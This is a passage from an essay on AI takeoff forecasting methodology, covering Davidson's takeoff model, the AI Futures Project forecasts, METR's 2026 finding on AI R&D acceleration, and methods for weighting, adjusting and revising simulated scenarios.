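The forecasters also combine methods, much as a reader might weight Davidson's two runs. One milestone they predict is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They run the model in three ways to estimate when it will arrive, extrapolating either coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI), AI company revenue, or METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Each forecaster then chooses their own weights for the three results.

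A simplified version of the uplift method shows how disagreement about the doubling time changes the forecast. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo thought in August 2026 that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times, and that the speed-up minus one was doubling every 5 months. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction, suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

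He also found that all three methods gave basically the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

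A forecaster can add a judgement to a distribution without replacing it, as Brendan Halstead did. He thinks AI's help with hardware research, which the model leaves out, makes very long takeoffs unlikely. So he gave each run a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. This halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and quarters the probability of one longer than ten. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum length.

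Separate distributions for each forecaster make it easier to distinguish new evidence from old disagreements. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They responded similarly to the evidence but still disagreed about the date. A pooled forecast would have shown the shift but not the disagreement. However, a few colleagues who built a model together aren't a sample of expert opinion, and their distributions don't include the view of anyone who rejects the model's structure.

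#### Testing only 18 and 36 months

The forecasters disagree most about how slow takeoff could be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises their distributions for the time from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This interval covers a later stretch of progress than Davidson's 20% to 100%. The medians differ by a factor of two, from 9 to 18 months, while the 90th percentiles differ by a factor of more than four, from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

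Some papers that use these forecasts test only two takeoff lengths. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also by Gan, studies rules for slowing AI development. It takes an 18-month takeoff from an example by the AI Futures Project and repeats the main results with 36 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on verifying agreements to restrain AI, uses the same two values. Both papers describe their numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Two values may be enough to check whether a conclusion holds under a slower takeoff. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, all but one of the main comparisons kept their direction.

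But the two values, 18 and 36 months, cover less of the uncertainty than they seem to. Every forecaster's median is 18 months or less and every 90th percentile is above 36 months, so each forecaster puts at least half of their probability at or below 18 months and more than 10% above 36. That leaves at most 40% between the two. Gan calls 36 months "a slow case", which is fair relative to the medians, but even the forecaster with the shortest 90th percentile gives a 10% chance to a takeoff of more than 43 months.

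The fast scenario matters more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan also tested a takeoff of 9 months. The model assumes that three competing companies each spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable, and Gan adjusts the strength of competition until that choice is in each company's interest. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition achieves this. If Gan keeps the strength that fits an 18-month takeoff, the companies still race, but they no longer settle on spending half. Tests at 18 and 36 months alone would have missed this problem, even though a forecaster with a 9-month median puts more than half of their probability on takeoffs shorter than 13 months.

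## Allowing for model error and revising the scenarios

Wider input ranges, better correlations and more runs do not change a model's equations. If the equations omit something important, every run omits it too, and the results may not include the true outcome, however widely the inputs vary.

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts, their curve rose to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Allowing for uncertainty in the curve's parameters could have moved that date, but every curve of that type reaches infinity on some date. World population growth began to slow around 1970. To predict that, the forecasters needed a different equation, because no choice of parameters would have produced a slowdown.

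### How the FTM spaces out the easy tasks

The FTM calculates the requirement for each share of tasks from the AGI training requirements and the effective FLOP gap. The code takes the seventh root of the gap, raises it to a fixed power, and divides the AGI requirements by the result. The power is 4 for 50% of tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10% and 9.5 for 5%.

This formula explains why raising only the requirement for the hardest tasks brings the investment boom forward. If AGI needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36 and the 20% requirement stays the same, the others change as follows:

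| Share of tasks | Requirement before (FLOP) | Requirement after (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Everything below 20% has become easier solely because of the formula, and the boom starts about two and a half years sooner. The boom also starts sooner if the AGI requirements rise from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 FLOP and the gap widens from 2 to 5 OOMs, even though these changes make the 20% milestone about three times as demanding.

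One critic of the model edited the code so that the requirements for AI to perform less than 20% of tasks are fixed fractions of the requirement for 20%. With AGI at 10^39 FLOP and a gap of 7 OOMs, takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. The critic also tried a case in which an algorithmic trick takes AI almost straight from 20% of tasks to all of them. Takeoff lasted less than a year in both versions of the code, but the original brought AGI forward by little more than a year and the edited version by 3.4 years. The original code made the early tasks harder, which delayed the boom by three years.

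Davidson can reasonably argue that if tasks bunch together above the 20% mark, they probably bunch together below it too, and the edited code leaves out that connection. But his own code doesn't match his expectations very well. He expected the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but in the code the whole distance below 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%.

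The same critic had a more general objection to any conclusion that a modeller reaches by changing only one input. Widening the gap in the FTM while AGI requirements stay fixed makes takeoff slower and AGI earlier, but whatever widens the gap in reality may also change other inputs. If many tasks resist automation, AI may also be a poor substitute for the people still doing research, and companies may not want to pay for AI that needs a lot of thinking time. When the critic changed all three inputs together, takeoff got slower and AGI arrived later.

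Some possibilities don't fit the model. For example, AI might automate the easy tasks and then run short of training data for the hard ones, so investors lose interest halfway through. Takeoff would then be slow even though AGI needed only moderate amounts of computation. A modeller who takes this possibility seriously has to write a second version of the spending equation and report both results, as they would for a disputed parameter.

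### Feedback takes time

Many models of AI improving itself use an equation in which the speed of progress depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of AI, k is a constant and *p* sets the strength of the feedback. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. In the models that economists have adapted to AI, this happens when the returns to software research are above 1.

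Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress. Modellers take the asymptote to mean that the equation stops working at some earlier point. Ord objects that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous. An AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time taken by one such cycle the generation time.

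If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by then. An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total stays finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on never total more than two years, but the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

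Ord borrows an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of their own computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now run twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The total approaches four years. Adding a minimum generation time changes how long the researchers need for 14 doublings, which is slightly more than 4 OOMs:

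| Shortest possible round | Time for 14 doublings (years) |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 |
| 1 month | 4.6 |
| 3 months | 6.3 |
| 6 months | 9.0 |

A modeller could get the same nine-year total without a minimum doubling time by making the first doubling take four and a half years instead of two. But the path would be wrong, because 11 of the 14 doublings would finish in the last year, compared with only two under a six-month minimum. Someone planning to react during takeoff would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions.

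Ord's result still allows a fast takeoff. Rounds of fixed length can give faster-than-exponential growth if each round improves AI by a larger factor than the one before. For example, if each round adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. At six months per round, that takes two and a half years. Ord's default is this sort of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

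The result matters most for the aggressive end of a range. The FTM ignores delays in training and deploying AI, and its fastest 1% of takeoffs last less than about four months. If training a new system takes three months, only one new generation could be trained during such a takeoff. A takeoff that fast could still happen if most of the gains came from shorter loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it, but the model should then describe that process.

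### Research judgement that is hard to measure

The AI Futures Model treats research taste as one skill with one rate of improvement. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the model by splitting that skill in two. *Transfer* is the share of an improvement in a small experiment that remains at full scale. *Validity* is how well the measured improvement corresponds to what researchers want, such as a more useful or more inventive model.

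AI can practise judging transfer, or whether a small run's result will hold in a large one, because the large run shows the outcome. Validity, or whether a better score reflects a real improvement, is harder to train because researchers may need months of real use to find out that it doesn't. In the AI Futures Model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Ron Bodkin kept that rate for transfer and guessed 0.5 for validity. With those rates, top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 when both rates are 3.

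Widening the range for the original model's single rate wouldn't have the same effect. A low value would delay the final milestone, but it would also slow the measurable half of research, where AI is visibly improving fast. Runs with that value would fit current data poorly, so the modeller would discard them.

Some evidence supports the split. On *TasteVal*, where AI designs experiments and sees the results, the best model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research without experimental results to go on. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, so the 60% could easily be off by ten points. The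 test also measures how good AI was in mid-2026, whereas Bodkin's result depends on how fast AI improves. The 0.5 is still a guess, and the 20-month delay depends on it.

### Adjusting the results by eye

No model can include every relevant factor, so forecasters often adjust the output by judgement. In 2023, Davidson made what he describes as a by-eye adjustment for two omissions. Sudden jumps in capability near AGI could make takeoff faster than the FTM allows, and delays in training and deploying AI could make it slower.

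| Percentile | Simulated takeoff (years) | Davidson's final view (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The median hardly moves because the two corrections roughly cancel there. The chance of a takeoff lasting under one year, interpolated between the percentiles, rises from about 15% to about 25%. At the slow end, the 80th percentile gets about 30% longer and the 90th gets 60% longer.

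An explicit rule comes close to these numbers. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, and making the simulated takeoffs 30% longer, gives a median of 3.2 years, an 80th percentile of 9.2 and a 90th of 15.4. Davidson's 90th percentile of 20 years is well above this, so he must have thought delays or other obstacles would matter more in worlds where takeoff was already slow. That is plausible, but readers can only discuss it if the rule is written down.

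One way to check an adjustment is to work out how likely its cause would have to be. Suppose the simulation is right except that it omits a possible sudden jump, which would always make takeoff shorter than a year. To raise the chance of a takeoff that short from 15% to 25%, the probability of a jump must be about 12%, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.15 ≈ 0.25. Someone who thinks a jump is much less likely than that should make a smaller adjustment.

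The adjustment is good enough to support broad conclusions, such as that a takeoff of under a year is a serious possibility and that the simulation's range is too narrow. It can't support precise ones. The simulation gives a 1% chance of takeoff in under 0.3 years and Davidson's final view gives 10%, so about nine tenths of that probability comes from his judgement rather than from the simulation's 10,000 runs. He said at the time that his probabilities were "still massively in flux". A policy that makes sense if the probability is 10% but not if it is 4% needs a separate argument about sudden jumps.

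### Discarding runs and weighting them

A modeller can use new evidence, rather than guesswork, to correct the distribution. Every run predicts the present as well as the future, so the modeller can compare the runs with what has happened. Davidson did a simple version of this by redrawing runs that overstated the capabilities of existing AI.

The simplest method is to discard every run whose prediction doesn't match the new figure. This works when the figure is nearly certain. When it is an estimate, it is better to keep all the runs and weight each by e^(−*z*²/2), where *z* is the distance between the run's prediction and the estimate, in standard errors on a log scale.

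In an invented example, a model's runs fall into three groups. They predict that AI is currently speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.1, 1.4 or 1.7, and a new study estimates 1.7. The table shows each group's share of the probability afterwards, depending on the study's typical error:

| Predicted speed-up | Share before | Discarding all mismatches | Typical error of a factor of 1.3 | Typical error of a factor of 1.1 |
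|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 0% | 44% | under 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 25% | 0% | 46% | 44% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 100% | 10% | 56% |

Discarding the mismatches gives all the probability to a group that should have about a tenth of it if the study is imprecise. Even then, the evidence substantially lowers the slow group's probability, from 71% to 44%.

Neither method helps if the equations are wrong. Some runs may match the new figure only because an unusual parameter value makes up for a missing mechanism, and those runs may forecast badly later. So a modeller should also check how likely the observation was under the model as a whole. Suppose they had given an alternative set of equations a 20% chance of being better, and the observation had a 4% chance under the old model and a 30% chance under the alternative. The alternative's probability rises to 0.2 × 0.30 ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.04), or 65%.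 One observation at the 4% level isn't enough to reject a model, because about one in every 25 will be that unlikely even if the model is good. But if it concerns the quantity that drives the whole forecast, the modeller should re-examine the equations before relying on the surviving runs.

It helps to decide in advance what would prompt a review of the model. A modeller can publish 5th and 95th percentiles for a few quantities that someone will measure within a year, and commit to reviewing the equations if a result falls outside them. Without that commitment, the modeller may be tempted to explain away each miss, or to revise only when the news supports a conclusion they already favour.

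### November 2026

In late 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after studying for 11 weeks whether AI was speeding up research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the central measurement. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that the pace had doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

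Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a log scale gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. In the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They concluded that their model had been wrong.

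They then left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged but kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Their milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In the remaining runs, the median date for this milestone was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because that speed-up implied slower growth than in the other remaining runs.

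Besides using the filter, the team extrapolated recent trends in research taste, which gave July or September 2027, and the speed-up that programmers report, which gave mid-2028. The forecasters all ended up expecting the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress, and they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

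Using several methods was wise. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval, the typical error is a factor of about 1.3, as in the middle case of the invented example. The 80% share adds more error, so a filter that treats 1.7 as exact will give overconfident results. When fewer than one run in 25 survives, the survivors are also an unusual sample from a model that its builders no longer trust. The team looked for the model's mistake in its parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

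#### Did progress double, and did AI cause it?

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI is 1.3. If the rate of progress did double but AI caused half of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is 1.4. Outsiders can't easily narrow this down, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

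The shape of the acceleration matters as well as its size. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the same graph is consistent with a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-time jump shouldn't be included in a growth rate. The apparent acceleration can also depend on the choice of measure. In *TasteVal*, the best models' compute efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final scores on the same tasks, their performance has doubled every 14.6 months with no break in the trend.

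In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers computing power for experiments a likely cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but experiments use chips too. If the cause was that Anthropic ran many more experiments, the modeller should raise the growth of research inputs and leave AI's own contribution roughly where it was. That would change takeoff much less than raising AI's contribution would, since the company can't keep multiplying its chips as fast as software can improve.

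#### Does faster research mean a faster takeoff?

Tadepalli also points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, while much of the disagreement about superintelligence concerns what happens afterwards. People who expect a long delay between superhuman AI researchers and AI that outperforms experts in every field usually attribute it to a shortage of data from those fields. METR's findings aren't evidence about that shortage. The objection is sound, and it fits Bodkin's model, in which measurable research speeds up now and the rest follows much later.

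Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Benchmark trends imply that AI can complete, at an 80% success rate, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google observes. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task lengths on benchmarks and in real work both doubled every four months, real work would run about 20 months behind. That lag would delay takeoff without slowing it. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would also slow takeoff.

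Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks needn't speed up progress at all. He says many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, and people still do the work that nobody can specify in advance. This is a strong argument against extrapolating from the share of tasks that AI handles. It is weaker against METR's results, which measure improvement in the models themselves, though only on well-specified tasks.

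Davidson's own response separates the two questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards AI automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards progress continuing to accelerate once it does. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better AI provides more research labour. He now considers this much stronger than he had thought.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments gets in the way. He considers this slightly stronger.
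3. More effort produces better AI. He considers this a bit stronger.

The middle stage moved least because the evidence counts only against the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps. Computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to reveal such a cap. Davidson considers the question unsettled and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. His approach is better for revising scenarios because it changes each input as much as the evidence about that input allows. Filtering whole runs changes all the inputs at once, through untested correlations.

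### Replacing old inputs

Several of Davidson's 2023 inputs are out of date, including the growth of software efficiency and the AGI training requirements, which a later revision cut by a factor of 10,000. He also took estimates of the AI market, at $10 billion to $100 billion, as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, leading AI companies' revenue has since grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that he covers. Revenue isn't the same as spending on chips, but it pays for chips, and the FTM's central value for growth in chip spending was 22% a year.

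A modeller should replace such inputs together. Entering faster software progress while leaving AGI at 10^36 FLOP and the gap at 4 OOMs would mix estimates from 2023 and 2026 into a scenario that nobody believes. If the aggressive value of an input has become its central value, the modeller also needs new evidence for both ends of the range.

A scenario can be ahead of events in one respect and behind in another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. In November, the speed-up from AI appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. These results are consistent because the earlier ones average many predictions and the November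 one concerns a single quantity. They show why "reality is slower than the scenario" is too vague to justify moving every date back.

Time that passes without full automation is also evidence of a slow takeoff. When AI reaches the 20% milestone, the FTM's 2023 distribution gives a median of 2.9 years to full automation. If three years then pass without it, about half the runs are ruled out, and the rest have a median total of about 6.5 years, which leaves another 3.5 years, longer than the original wait. Someone who still says "three years away" at that point may be reasonable, though if research has been accelerating in the meantime, they should also give more weight to runs that match that acceleration.
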